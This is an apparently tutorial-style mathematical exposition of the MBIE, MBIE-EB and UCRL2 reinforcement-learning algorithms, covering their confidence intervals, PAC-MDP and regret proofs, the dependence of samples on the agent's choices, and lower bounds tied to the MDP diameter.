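MBIE grew out of a strategy for the k-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among k slot-machine arms with unknown average payoffs. The agent computes a confidence interval for each arm's average and pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. That arm is close to the best one if its interval is narrow, and pulling it provides useful information if the interval is wide. Earlier attempts to extend this strategy to MDPs used intervals for normally distributed data and included no proofs.

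An MBIE agent keeps two intervals for each state-action pair. Suppose it has tried action a in state s n times, with an average reward r^ and observed next-state frequencies p^. The reward interval contains every r~ with

    |r~ - r^| <= sqrt( ln(2/delta_R) / (2n) )

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its mean. The transition interval contains every probability distribution p~ over next states with

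    sum over s' of |p~(s') - p^(s')| <= sqrt( 2 [ ln(2^S - 2) - ln(delta_T) ] / n )

Delta_R and delta_T are the failure probabilities allowed for each interval. (The 2008 paper has m instead of n in the second formula, but its proof uses n.) With two states and delta_T = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.39 after 100 tries and 0.039 after 10,000. Both formulas assume that the n observations are independent draws, which is not guaranteed in an MDP.

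The agent then solves an optimistic version of the usual equation for discounted values:

    Q~(s, a) = max over r~ of r~
               + gamma * max over p~ of [ sum over s' of p~(s') max over a' of Q~(s', a') ]

Here r~ and p~ range over the two intervals, and Q~(s, a) is 1/(1 - gamma), the largest possible value, for any pair the agent has never tried. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest Q~. It solves the equation by starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most gamma.

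To find the maximum over p~, the agent moves as much probability as the interval allows to the next state with the highest value, and takes it from the states with the lowest values. For example, suppose three next states have values 10, 5 and 0 and observed frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the interval has radius 0.4. The agent adds 0.2 to the best state and removes 0.2 from the worst, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0 and raises the expected value from 6.5 to 8.5. *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation* (Strehl and Littman, 2005), an earlier version of the analysis, calls this principle the Pangloss assumption, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

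In the 2008 version, the agent ignores any observations of a state-action pair after the first m. This cutoff is there for the proof, which can handle only a limited number of policy changes. In Strehl and Littman's experiments, a very large or infinite m worked better.

They also introduced a simpler variant, MBIE-EB, where EB stands for exploration bonus. The agent plans with its plain estimates and adds a bonus that shrinks as n grows:

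    Q~(s, a) = r^ + gamma * sum over s' of p^(s') max over a' of Q~(s', a') + beta / sqrt(n)

    beta = (1/(1 - gamma)) sqrt( ln(2 S A m / delta) / 2 )

A single bonus is enough because it only has to cover the error in an estimate of Q*(s, a), the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the agent tries the pair, the reward plus gamma times V* of the next state is a random number between 0 and 1/(1 - gamma) with mean Q*(s, a). Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these numbers because V* is fixed, even though the agent does not know it. The bonus therefore depends on the number of states S only through a logarithm, whereas the radius of MBIE's transition interval grows with the square root of S. MBIE-EB also needs less computation, since an MBIE agent must sort the possible next states by value every time it updates a pair.

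The theory requires far larger bonuses than work well in practice. RiverSwim, a test problem in the 2008 paper, has six states in a row. The agent earns 5 at the downstream end and 10,000 at the upstream end, which it reaches only by swimming repeatedly against the current. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gamma = 0.95 and delta = 0.1, the theoretical formula gives a beta of at least 33 for any m. The best value in the paper's search was 0.4.

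All four algorithms they tested (MBIE, MBIE-EB, R-MAX and E3) learned to do well on RiverSwim within 5,000 steps. In their other problem, SixArms, the arms most likely to lead to a reward lead to the smallest ones. The two MBIE variants soon ruled out the poor arms, while R-MAX and E3 either settled too early on an inferior policy or wasted many tries on clearly worse arms. Ma and Lee report a similar gap on Chain, a standard five-state test. Over 1,000 steps, the average total reward was 3,462 for MBIE-EB, 3,090 for R-MAX and 3,473 for their own algorithm.

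SixArms shows where MBIE's advantage over R-MAX comes from. On a k-armed bandit, which is an MDP with one state and k actions, an R-MAX agent tries every arm m times, however bad the early results. An MBIE agent stops trying an arm once the upper end of its interval falls below that of a better arm. When the arms differ clearly, MBIE provably needs fewer tries. The worst-case bounds do not reflect this advantage. MBIE's bound is worse than R-MAX's by a logarithmic factor, because all its intermediate intervals have to be correct as well as the final ones.

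### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to any finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, and to any epsilon and delta between 0 and 1. With a suitable choice of m, delta_R and delta_T, the MBIE agent's policy is epsilon-optimal from its current state, with probability at least 1 - delta, on all but

    S^2 A / ( epsilon^3 (1 - gamma)^6 )

steps, up to constants and logarithms. MBIE-EB has the same bound. For the stay-or-move MDP with gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, the expression equals eight billion, so it is a statement about how learning time scales and not a useful forecast.

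The proof compares three MDPs. M is the true one. M~ is the agent's optimistic model, and pi is the policy that is best in M~, which the agent follows until its model changes. M' is a hybrid that agrees with M on the known pairs, those the agent has tried at least m times, and with M~ on all other pairs. Let e = epsilon/3, and let P be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair within the next H steps, where H is the discounting horizon from the analysis of R-MAX, computed here for accuracy e instead of epsilon. Then

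    V(A_t, s_t) >= H-step value of A_t in M
                >= H-step value of pi in M'  -  P/(1 - gamma)
                >= value of pi in M'  -  e  -  P/(1 - gamma)
                >= value of pi in M~  -  2e  -  P/(1 - gamma)
                >= V*(s_t)  -  2e  -  P/(1 - gamma)

The first line holds because rewards are never negative, so cutting off the later ones cannot raise the value. The second holds because the agent in M and the policy pi in M' behave identically until the agent tries an unknown pair, after which the difference in value is at most 1/(1 - gamma). The third holds because, with discounting, rewards more than H steps ahead add at most e. The fourth follows from the simulation lemma, since M' and M~ differ only on known pairs, where the estimates are accurate.

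The last line is optimism, meaning that Q~ is at least Q* for every pair if every interval contains the true value. The repeated substitution can start from 1/(1 - gamma), which is at least as large as any true value. In each round the agent maximises over options that include the true reward and the true transition probabilities, so the result cannot fall below Q*.

If P is below e(1 - gamma), the total shortfall is below 3e = epsilon, and the step is not a bad one. Otherwise the agent may soon try an unknown pair, and counting these tries as in the analysis of discounted R-MAX again gives at most about

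    S A m  *  1/(epsilon (1 - gamma))  *  H

bad steps. The factor H is there because the H-step windows that begin at neighbouring steps overlap, and one try of an unknown pair may fall in many of them. The argument counts windows at least H steps apart. These are not independent either, but in each one the chance of trying an unknown pair is at least e(1 - gamma) whatever happened before it, which is enough.

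The threshold m is of order S/(epsilon^2 (1 - gamma)^4), the same as for R-MAX. This is because the simulation lemma allows errors of order epsilon (1 - gamma)^2 in the estimates, and the number of tries needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

The proof does not depend on whether the agent can return to a state it has left. As with discounted R-MAX, no mixing time is needed, because discounting limits the relevant future to about 1/(1 - gamma) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The comparison with V*(s_t) starts from the state the agent has actually reached, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent only on the steps leading up to the mistake. An MBIE agent is no more careful than an R-MAX agent about the "quit" action that leads to a dead end.

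Strehl and colleagues later turned this argument into a general theorem about any agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate. The theorem requires that the estimates be optimistic, that they be accurate for the agent's policy in an MDP that keeps the true dynamics on known pairs, and that the agent update estimates or try unknown pairs only a limited number of times. None of these conditions restricts the MDP. The theorem also covers Delayed Q-learning, which stores no transition model, with a bound of S A / (epsilon^4 (1 - gamma)^8) up to logarithms.

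The limit on tries of unknown pairs does rest on one assumption, that every try teaches the agent something. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do not always see their rewards, for example because the human supervisor who provides them has left. If the agent can never see the reward of some action, the count for that reward never grows, the bonus never shrinks, and an MBIE-EB agent may keep returning to the action forever. By contrast, a state that the agent can visit only once is harmless to MBIE's guarantee, because the agent soon runs out of chances to err there. The paper's agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen, and uses a second instance of MBIE-EB to seek out the rewards it could observe. These changes recover a polynomial bound, measured against the best policy for the worst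 case.

### Mistakes bounded in number but not in time

The theorem does not limit when the bad steps occur, and no theorem of this generality could. Suppose an agent starts in a state where every action has a one-in-a-million chance of moving it to a second state and otherwise leaves it in place. On average it takes a million steps to reach the second state, and it begins to make mistakes only then, because it has never tried any action there. The chance could be arbitrarily small, so no bound that depends only on S, A, epsilon, delta and gamma can limit the time of the last mistake.

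The agent's ignorance of the second state during the long wait does not make its current policy a bad one. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, H is about 57, and the agent's chance of reaching the second state within 57 steps is about 0.006%, far below the threshold e(1 - gamma), here 0.33%.

The PAC-MDP definition differs from the original "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant devised for classifiers and in which the learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then produces a good rule. A PAC-MDP agent does not have to produce anything or know when its policy has become near-optimal. Strehl and colleagues compare the definition to Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model, in which a learner makes a sequence of predictions and the theory limits the total number of errors.

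Because the count ignores how much reward each bad step loses, Strehl and Littman add a second score, the average loss. The loss at step t is V*(s_t) minus the discounted reward that the agent collects from step t to the end of the run, and the average is over all steps. They prove that a PAC-MDP agent also has a small average loss after polynomially many steps. A bad step can lose at most 1/(1 - gamma) in expectation, so C bad steps add at most epsilon to the average once the run is longer than C/(epsilon (1 - gamma)) steps. The rest of the proof bounds how far the collected reward differs from its expected value by chance. At each step, the reward received plus the discounted value expected from the next step differs from the value expected at the current step by an amount that has mean zero, given everything that came before. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so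 Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's, bounds their sum even though they are not independent.

The average loss still starts each comparison from the state the agent has reached. In the example with two one-way doors and gamma = 0.9, choosing the wrong door produces a loss of 8.1 at the first step. Averaged over a long run, this loss becomes negligible, although the agent earns a tenth of what it could have earned.

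### Three states and a misleading estimate

The proof relies on the intervals containing the true values, and the formulas for the intervals assume independent draws. The Markov property alone doesn't guarantee independence. It makes the next state depend only on the current state s and action a, but the number of times the agent takes a in s may still depend on earlier outcomes.

Strehl and Littman show the problem in an appendix, using an MDP with three states and one action. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads to state 1 or state 3, each with probability 1/2. State 3 leads only to itself, so the MDP is non-communicating because the agent cannot get from state 3 back to the others.

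Suppose we estimate the probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 once the agent has left state 2 on m occasions. It must have gone to state 1 on each of the first m - 1, because otherwise it would be stuck in state 3. The estimate is therefore 1 or (m - 1)/m, depending on the last move. With m = 10 it is 1 or 0.9, while the true probability is 0.5, and a larger m moves the estimate closer to 1.

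The observations are not independent, since a tenth observation exists only if the first nine were all returns to state 1. The proof still works because ten observations are very unlikely. The agent reaches state 2 for the m-th time with probability 2^-(m-1), which for m = 10 is 1/512. If the agent makes ten observations, its estimate is certain to be wrong. But the probability that it both makes ten observations and has a wrong estimate is only 1/512, and the theorem allows for failure with probability delta.

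Ten independent tosses of a fair coin would give a misleading result more often. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 11 have at least nine heads, so the chance is 11/1024. The agent can produce only two of these sequences, ten returns in a row or nine returns followed by a move to state 3, so its chance is 2/1024. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independence, gives an upper bound of about 0.041 for the coin, and this bound also holds for the agent.

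### Claim C1

Strehl and Littman prove that this holds in general. Their Claim C1 concerns one state-action pair and any fixed sequence of m outcomes, each a next state and a reward. The probability that the agent tries the pair at least m times and sees exactly this sequence is at most the probability that m independent draws produce it.

Call the outcomes x_1 to x_m, and write p(x) for the probability that a single try of the pair has outcome x. Let W_i be the event that the agent tries the pair at least i times, and Z_i the event that it does so and that the first i outcomes are x_1 to x_i. The claim is that

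    Pr[Z_m] <= p(x_1) p(x_2) ... p(x_m)

1. Since Z_m can occur only if Z_1, Z_2 and so on have occurred, its probability is a product of conditional probabilities: Pr[Z_m] = Pr[Z_1] Pr[Z_2 | Z_1] ... Pr[Z_m | Z_(m-1)].
2. For Z_i to follow Z_(i-1), the agent must try the pair again and the outcome must be x_i. Each factor is therefore Pr[W_i | Z_(i-1)] times the probability that the i-th outcome is x_i, given W_i and Z_(i-1).
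3. By the Markov property, once the agent is in s and takes a, the outcome has the same distribution whatever the agent saw before. The second part of each factor is therefore p(x_i).
4. The first part, Pr[W_i | Z_(i-1)], is a probability and so is at most 1. Dropping it from every factor can only increase the product, and what remains is p(x_1) p(x_2) ... p(x_m).

All the dependence between samples comes from the factors that step 4 drops. These factors account for whether the agent tries the state-action pair again, and they can only make a given sequence less likely. The table shows the probabilities for the three-state example with m = 3, where "back" means a move from state 2 to state 1 and "out" means a move from state 2 to state 3.

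| First three outcomes | Independent draws | Agent in the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| back, back, back | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| back, back, out | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Each of the six other sequences | 1/8 | 0 |
| Fewer than three tries | 0 | 3/4 |

Each sequence of n outcomes is at most as likely for the agent as for independent draws, so the same is true of the total probability of all sequences whose estimate lies outside the interval. Any bound on the chance that n independent draws give such an estimate therefore also bounds the chance that the agent makes n tries and gets one.

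The agent's count at any moment is itself random, so the proof must cover every possible count. It allows a failure probability of delta/(2SAm) for each of the two intervals, for each of the SA pairs and for each count from 1 to m, which adds up to delta at most. (The paper's proof states delta/2 for this total, a slip of a factor of two that changes only constants.)

Research on bandits offers another way to see the claim. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) describes an imaginary table with an endless list of independent rewards for each arm, all drawn before the experiment begins. The i-th pull of an arm reveals the i-th entry in its list. *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) calls this the reward-stack model and takes it from a textbook by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári. The textbook presents it alongside the usual description,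 in which each reward is drawn when the arm is pulled.

The same picture works for an MDP if each state-action pair has its own stack of outcomes. The entries are independent because nothing the agent does affects them. The agent's choices and earlier outcomes determine only how far down each stack it reads. With high probability, the first n entries of every stack give an accurate estimate for every n up to m, in which case the agent's estimates are accurate wherever it stops. In the three-state example, the stack for state 2 is a list of fair coin tosses, and the agent reads down to the first "out". This version also covers continuously varying rewards, where any single sequence has probability zero and Claim C1, read literally, is vacuous.

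Researchers still rely on both forms of the argument. *Variance Reduction Methods for Sublinear Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats the three-state example and the claim, and uses them to derive a bound for the observations an agent collects between any two given tries of a pair. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns against treating the number of pulls as fixed, since it depends on earlier rewards. It uses a bound that holds for every stack length at or above a minimum, so an arm with fewer pulls needs separate treatment. MBIE doesn't need this because its intervals start at the first try, and a pair with no tries gets the largest possible value.

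The claim gives only upper limits on the probability of events, and Strehl and Littman restrict it to that use. It does not imply that an estimate is accurate given that the agent has made m tries, which is false in the three-state example. It also does not imply that the estimates are right on average. According to *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), the average reward that common bandit algorithms record for an arm is too low in expectation, because an arm with unlucky early results gets fewer chances to recover. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that the bias can be positive if the data also determine when the experiment stops and which arm the analyst reports.

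### Why a communicating MDP does not make samples independent

The three-state example probably explains the mistaken idea that MBIE assumes a non-communicating MDP. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) lists the assumptions of R-MAX, UCRL2 and MBIE as ergodic, communicating and non-communicating, respectively. It also correctly notes, citing Strehl and Littman, that samples can be dependent in a non-communicating MDP, but the MBIE proof overcomes this difficulty.

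Starre and colleagues also write that in a communicating MDP the samples are independent and identically distributed because of the Markov property, but this is not true in general. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so it is communicating, and even ergodic. Consider a bandit in which a safe arm always pays 0.4 and a risky arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent pulls each arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the higher average so far. If the risky arm pays 0 at first, the agent never pulls it again. A second observation of the risky arm therefore implies that the first was 1, just as a second departure from state 2 implies that the first led back to state 1. After the agent's third pull, its recorded average for the risky arm is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected value of that average is 0.375, although the arm's true mean is 0.5.

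In the three-state example, the environment prevents further tries after a certain outcome, whereas in the bandit the agent decides against them. In a communicating MDP, the agent can return to a state and repeat an action, but it may choose not to. MBIE is designed to save tries by dropping actions with poor early results. The width of its interval for an action depends only on the number of tries, so the interval does not widen while the agent avoids that action.

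Claim C1 covers both cases, because its proof holds no matter why a further try fails to happen. The samples are exactly independent if the agent is certain to complete m tries whatever it observes, because every factor dropped in step 4 of the proof then equals 1 and the inequality becomes an equality. An R-MAX agent on a bandit satisfies this condition, since it tries each arm m times before relying on any average. So does any agent in an ergodic MDP with only one action, since it visits every state infinitely often.

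The claim requires step 3, where every try of the pair draws from the same distribution p, whatever has happened before. In the stack picture, each stack must hold draws from one distribution, so that it makes no difference when or how the agent reaches the next entry. An MDP guarantees this for an agent that observes the exact state. As Starre and colleagues point out, an agent that sees only groups of similar states loses the guarantee, because two tries of an action in the same group may start from different states with different transition probabilities.

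## UCRL2: regret and the finite diameter

UCRL2 plans with confidence intervals much like MBIE's, but its theorem bounds regret against the optimal long-run average reward, so no discount factor limits how much reward a single mistake can lose. The finite diameter D provides that limit. The proof uses D to bound how much more reward the agent's optimistic model can predict from one state than from another. The proof does not require the agent to visit every state, and it does not use D to make the agent's observations independent.

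### From the slowest policy to the fastest

UCRL2 improves on an earlier algorithm, UCRL. Auer and Ortner prove in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning* that UCRL's expected regret grows logarithmically with the number of steps if every policy reaches every state from every other state. They call such MDPs unichain, but the term used here is ergodic.

The proof relies on ergodicity throughout. In an ergodic MDP, each policy spends a fixed long-run fraction of its time in each state, and a theorem by Cho and Meyer limits how far these fractions shift when the transition probabilities change slightly, so accurate transition estimates give an accurate estimate of a policy's gain. The proof also needs the agent to keep collecting data on every state-action pair that its policy uses. Let T_M be the longest expected travel time between any two states under any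 policy. Whatever policy the agent follows, it reaches any given state within 2 T_M steps with probability at least 1/2. A poor policy therefore cannot run for long before the agent has enough data to detect that it is poor.

In the hold-or-jump MDP, T_M is 10, because an agent that always holds takes ten steps on average to switch states, whereas the diameter is 2. In the stay-or-move MDP, T_M is infinite, so UCRL's theorem does not apply, although the diameter is 1.

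Auer and Ortner conjectured that a slightly modified algorithm would also have logarithmic regret in communicating MDPs. They noted that a proof "would need a different analysis", because Cho and Meyer's theorem does not hold in general for these MDPs, and asked whether mixing time could be defined by the fastest policy instead of the slowest. Jaksch and colleagues gave such an analysis for UCRL2, using the diameter in place of T_M.

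### Episodes and plausible MDPs

A UCRL2 agent needs to know the states, the actions and the allowed failure probability delta. It does not need the diameter, a mixing time or the number of steps T. It works in episodes and follows one stationary policy in each. When episode k starts, at step t_k, it does the following.

1. For each state-action pair, compute the average reward r^ and the next-state frequencies p^ from the n tries so far.
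2. Form the set of plausible MDPs, which contains every MDP whose mean rewards r~ (between 0 and 1) and transition probabilities p~ satisfy, for every pair,

       |r~ - r^| <= sqrt( 7 log(2 S A t_k / delta) / (2n) )

       sum over s' of |p~(s') - p^(s')| <= sqrt( 14 S log(2 A t_k / delta) / n )

   with n replaced by 1 if the agent has never tried the pair.
3. Find a policy and a plausible MDP that together have a gain within 1/sqrt(t_k) of the highest that any policy achieves in any plausible MDP.
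4. Follow this policy until the agent has tried some pair as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together (or once, if the pair was new). Then start the next episode.

Each UCRL2 episode ends when a state-action pair is visited for the first time or its visit count doubles, so there are at most SA log2(8T/(SA)) episodes in T steps. With 20 states and 4 actions, UCRL2 uses at most about 2,300 policies in 4.7 billion steps.

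UCRL2's intervals, unlike MBIE's, depend on t_k as well as on n. The interval for an action the agent avoids therefore slowly widens, and the action may look attractive again. The dependence on t_k also keeps the total failure probability small over an unlimited run, because at step t the true MDP lies outside the plausible set with probability below delta/(15 t^6).

Jaksch and colleagues calculate this probability as if the n observations of a pair were independent draws, and sum it over n from 1 to t - 1. The argument with stacks of outcomes, from the analysis of MBIE, justifies this in any MDP, communicating or not. They also state that the rewards are independent given the number of times each pair was tried. This is not true in general, because the agent's choices, and therefore the counts, depend on earlier rewards. The slip is harmless, since Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved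 Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, handle the same step with a martingale argument and get a bound of the same order.

### Extended value iteration

In step 3 the agent has to search over infinitely many MDPs. Extended value iteration does this by merging them into one. In the merged MDP, an action in state s consists of an ordinary action a together with a plausible reward and a plausible transition distribution for it. A policy in the merged MDP is therefore a policy plus a choice of plausible MDP, and the agent can look for the policy with the highest gain in the usual way. It starts from u_0(s) = 0 and repeats

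    u_(i+1)(s) = max over a of [ r~(s, a)
                 + max over plausible p~ of ( sum over s' of p~(s') u_i(s') ) ]

where r~(s, a) is the highest plausible reward. The agent solves the inner maximum as in MBIE, by shifting probability towards the best next state.

The value u_i(s) is the largest expected total reward over i steps from s in the merged MDP. Without discounting it keeps growing, but the increase per round settles at the optimal gain. The agent stops iterating when the largest and smallest increases across states differ by less than 1/sqrt(t_k). For example, if the agent knew the stay-or-move MDP exactly, the values for A and B would be 0 and 0, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 2. In the second round both values increase by 1, the optimal gain, so the agent stops iterating.

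Ordinary value iteration can fail to converge. For example, if an agent switches between two states at every step and receives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, the increases in the two states' values alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. This cannot happen in extended value iteration, because in each iteration every state, including the best state itself, has some probability of leading to the same best state, which prevents periodic behavior. Fruit and colleagues use a different set of intervals and get the same effect by adding a small probability of staying in the current state.

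The proof first uses the finite diameter here. The increases settle at a common value only if the optimal gain of the merged MDP is the same from every state. With two disconnected rooms that give rewards of 1 and 0.1, the increases would stay 0.9 apart and the agent would never stop iterating. Jaksch and colleagues therefore prove convergence if the plausible set contains at least one communicating MDP. The true MDP is communicating because its diameter is finite, so the condition holds whenever the set contains it.

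This use places no restriction on the true MDP. UCRL2's intervals always have positive width, so the set also contains an MDP that mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every estimate p^. Every transition in that MDP has positive probability, so the MDP is communicating. The computation therefore converges whatever the true MDP is like.

### The "travel there first" argument

The second use is the important one. Jaksch and colleagues show that in every round the values computed by extended value iteration satisfy

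    max over s of u_i(s)  -  min over s of u_i(s)  <=  D

where D is the diameter of the *true* MDP, although the values belong to the optimistic one.

If the true MDP is plausible, u_i(s'') exceeds u_i(s') by at most D for any two states s' and s''. An agent starting in s' can first travel to s'' by the fastest route in the true MDP, which takes at most D steps on average. This route is available in the merged MDP because the true rewards and transitions are among the options there. On arrival, the agent can follow the best i-step plan from s'' for the remaining steps. Compared with an agent that started in s'', it misses at most D rewards on average, each at most 1, so u_i(s') is at least u_i(s'') - D.

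This journey takes place only in the agent's optimistic model. The argument requires a route from every state to every other, and the route may differ for each pair, which is the definition of a communicating MDP. The policy that the agent actually follows need not take any of these routes.

### How D enters the regret

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 - delta, from any starting state and for every T > 1,

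    Regret(T) <= 34 D S sqrt( A T log(T/delta) )

If the true MDP is plausible, the optimistic gain, written rho~, is at least rho* - 1/sqrt(t_k). Up to a small error, it is therefore enough to bound how far the agent's rewards fall short of rho~. Let w be the values u_i, shifted by a constant so that they lie between -D/2 and D/2. When extended value iteration stops, rho~ and w nearly solve the optimality equation of the optimistic MDP. Rearranging that equation gives, for each step in state s with action a,

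    rho~ - r(s, a)  =   r~(s, a) - r(s, a)
                      + sum over s' of [ p~(s') - p(s') ] w(s')
                      + sum over s' of p(s') w(s')  -  w(s)

The first line is the error in the reward, and D plays no part in it.

The second line is the error in the transitions, where D multiplies the width of the interval. The total difference between p~ and p is at most twice the width, and no entry of w exceeds D/2 in absolute value, so each step adds at most D sqrt(14 S log(2AT/delta) / n) to the regret. The count n may date from the start of the episode, but the doubling rule keeps it from falling far behind the current count. Jaksch and colleagues sum 1/sqrt(n) over all steps and get a factor of order sqrt(SAT). The interval contributes a further sqrt(S), because it must cover errors spread over S next states. Multiplying these by D gives D S sqrt(AT), the rate in the theorem.

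The third line compares the expected value of the next state with the value of the current one. If we replace the expected value with the value of the state the agent actually reaches, the differences form a martingale difference sequence with terms of size at most D, so Azuma's inequality bounds their sum by about D sqrt(T). The remaining term is the change in w from one state to the next, which sums over an episode to the value of the last state minus the value of the first, again at most D. This sum adds up to D to the regret in each episode, which is a good reason for the agent to change its policy rarely.

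The table evaluates these terms for D = 10, S = 20, A = 4, delta = 0.05 and T = 10^12.

| Source of regret | Bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the rewards, and stopping value iteration early | (sqrt(14 log(2SAT/delta)) + 2) (sqrt(2) + 1) sqrt(SAT) | 0.53 billion |
| Errors in the transitions | D sqrt(14 S log(2AT/delta)) (sqrt(2) + 1) sqrt(SAT) | 20.7 billion |
| Chance in the next state | D sqrt(2.5 T log(8T/delta)) | 0.09 billion |
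| Starting new episodes | D S A log2(8T/(SA)) | 29,000 |

The transition errors account for nearly all of the total of about 21 billion. The simplified formula with the constant 34 gives 75 billion, or 0.075 per step.

### Why the agent need not visit every state

Every term in the proof is a sum over steps the agent takes. A state-action pair the agent never tries has a wide confidence interval but adds nothing to the regret. UCRL's proof, by contrast, depends on each policy returning to each of its states often enough to correct a wrong estimate.

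An agent that keeps to a small part of the MDP cannot accumulate a large regret there. As it repeats the same state-action pairs, its estimates for them improve and its average reward approaches the optimistic gain, which is at least about rho*. If it is not yet earning nearly the optimal reward, its estimates must still be wrong for some pairs it keeps visiting. In the stay-or-move MDP, for example, an agent that stays in A soon has good evidence that staying gives a reward of 0. Its plausible set still contains MDPs in which moving leads to a higher reward, so its next policy moves.

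### Sample size and logarithmic regret

In the example, the main theorem is uninformative for a long time. No learner's regret can exceed T, since rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bound falls below T only when

    T > 34^2 D^2 S^2 A log(T/delta) = 185 million * log(T/delta)

With delta = 0.05 this happens at about 4.7 billion steps, for an MDP with only 80 state-action pairs.

The bound also tells us how long the agent needs to come within epsilon of the optimal gain. Jaksch and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 - delta, the average regret per step is at most epsilon once

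    T >= 4 * 34^2 * ( D^2 S^2 A / epsilon^2 ) * log( 34 D S A / (delta epsilon) )

For epsilon = 0.1 in the example, this is 1.15 trillion steps. The number of steps grows as 1/epsilon^2, compared with 1/epsilon^5 in the R-MAX bound, or 1/epsilon^9 when the mixing time is about D/epsilon.

The square root of T is a worst-case rate. Let g be the gap between the optimal gain and the best gain below it that any policy has from any starting state. With delta set to 1/(3T), the expected regret is at most

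    34^2 D^2 S^2 A log(T) / g  +  terms that do not grow with T

The proof first shows that at most 34^2 D^2 S^2 A log(T/delta)/epsilon^2 steps fall in episodes whose average regret exceeds epsilon. This resembles the PAC-MDP count of bad steps, except that the comparison is with rho*. The proof then sets epsilon to g/2, because a policy with average regret below g/2 must be optimal if the episode is long enough for its average reward to be close to the policy's gain. The required length is a kind of mixing time, but it affects only the terms that do not grow with T. If g = 0.1 in the example, the leading term at T = 10^15 is 64 billion, while the square-root bound is 2.6 trillion.

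Jaksch and colleagues also consider an MDP that changes l - 1 times while its diameter stays at most D. An agent that restarts UCRL2 on a fixed schedule has regret of at most 65 l^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S sqrt(A log(T/delta)). Regret here is measured against the best policy for each period between changes.

### Why regret bounds depend on the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds. A learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the MDP, and even the best policy may need D steps to get back. A poor choice in a bandit loses one step's reward, but here it can lose about D steps' reward. The best achievable worst-case regret for a bandit with B arms is of order sqrt(BT). Treating the MDP as a bandit with SA arms, each of which takes about D steps to try, suggests regret of order sqrt(DSAT).

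They confirm this with a lower bound. For any learner, and any S and A of at least 10, D of at least 20 log_A(S) and T of at least DSA, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least

    0.015 sqrt( D S A T )

The proof builds the MDP from copies of a two-state problem in which one state gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1. Every action in the reward-1 state moves the agent to the reward-0 state with probability 4/D. Each action in the reward-0 state moves the agent to the reward-1 state with probability 4/D, except for one action in one copy, which has a slightly higher probability. Extra actions let the agent travel between copies, which form a tree.

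The agent must find the one better action among roughly SA/4 candidates. The better action succeeds with probability d + e, and the others with probability d = 4/D. Successes are rare, so each try reveals little, and the agent needs about d/e^2 tries of each candidate to tell the two rates apart. If e is so small that T steps are barely enough to test every candidate this many times, the agent misses about e/(4d) of reward on most steps, which adds up to regret of order sqrt(DSAT).

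When T = DSA, the lower bound is 0.015T, so for any large T there is a communicating MDP with diameter T/(SA) in which the learner's expected regret is at least 1.5% of T. Assuming a finite diameter is useful only because the bound also shows how regret depends on the diameter's size. The paper's cautious "seems" was justified, since the span of the bias can replace D and can be finite when the diameter is not.

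In *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) raise the constant in the lower bound. They arrange similar two-state blocks in a binary tree, so the agent needs only three actions per state for travel, whereas the older construction uses about half of the actions. They prove a constant of 0.0200 for at least 40 states and 10 actions, and 0.0291 for at least 100 of each, with further conditions on D and T. Some of their results need only five actions.

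They also warn against comparing 34 directly with 0.015, because the upper bound holds with high probability and contains a logarithm, whereas the lower bound concerns expected regret and has none. The two bounds are nonetheless far apart. The four-action example does not meet the conditions of the lower bound, but D = 30, S = 20 and A = 10 do. With these values, the upper bound falls below T at about 119 billion steps, where the lower bound is about 400,000.

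### Closing the gap

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of sqrt(DS), ignoring constants and logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right dependence on both D and S, and later work proved this.

The factor sqrt(D) comes from treating every transition error as if it could cost the full range of w. In the two-state problem from the lower bound, suppose the agent moves between states with probability 0.01 per step, so that the diameter is 100. The two states' values differ by about 50, but the next state's value has a variance of only about 25, because the agent rarely moves. Its typical deviation is therefore 5. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2B, has a separate interval for each next state, based on Bernstein's inequality, which gives a narrower interval when the variance is small. Their proof weights each error by how far that state's value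 lies from the average next value. Over T steps the variances add up to order DT instead of D^2 T, and the regret is of order

    sqrt( D G S A T )

up to logarithms, where G is the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair. If every action has at most two possible outcomes, this matches the lower bound. If any state can follow any other, a factor of sqrt(S) remains.

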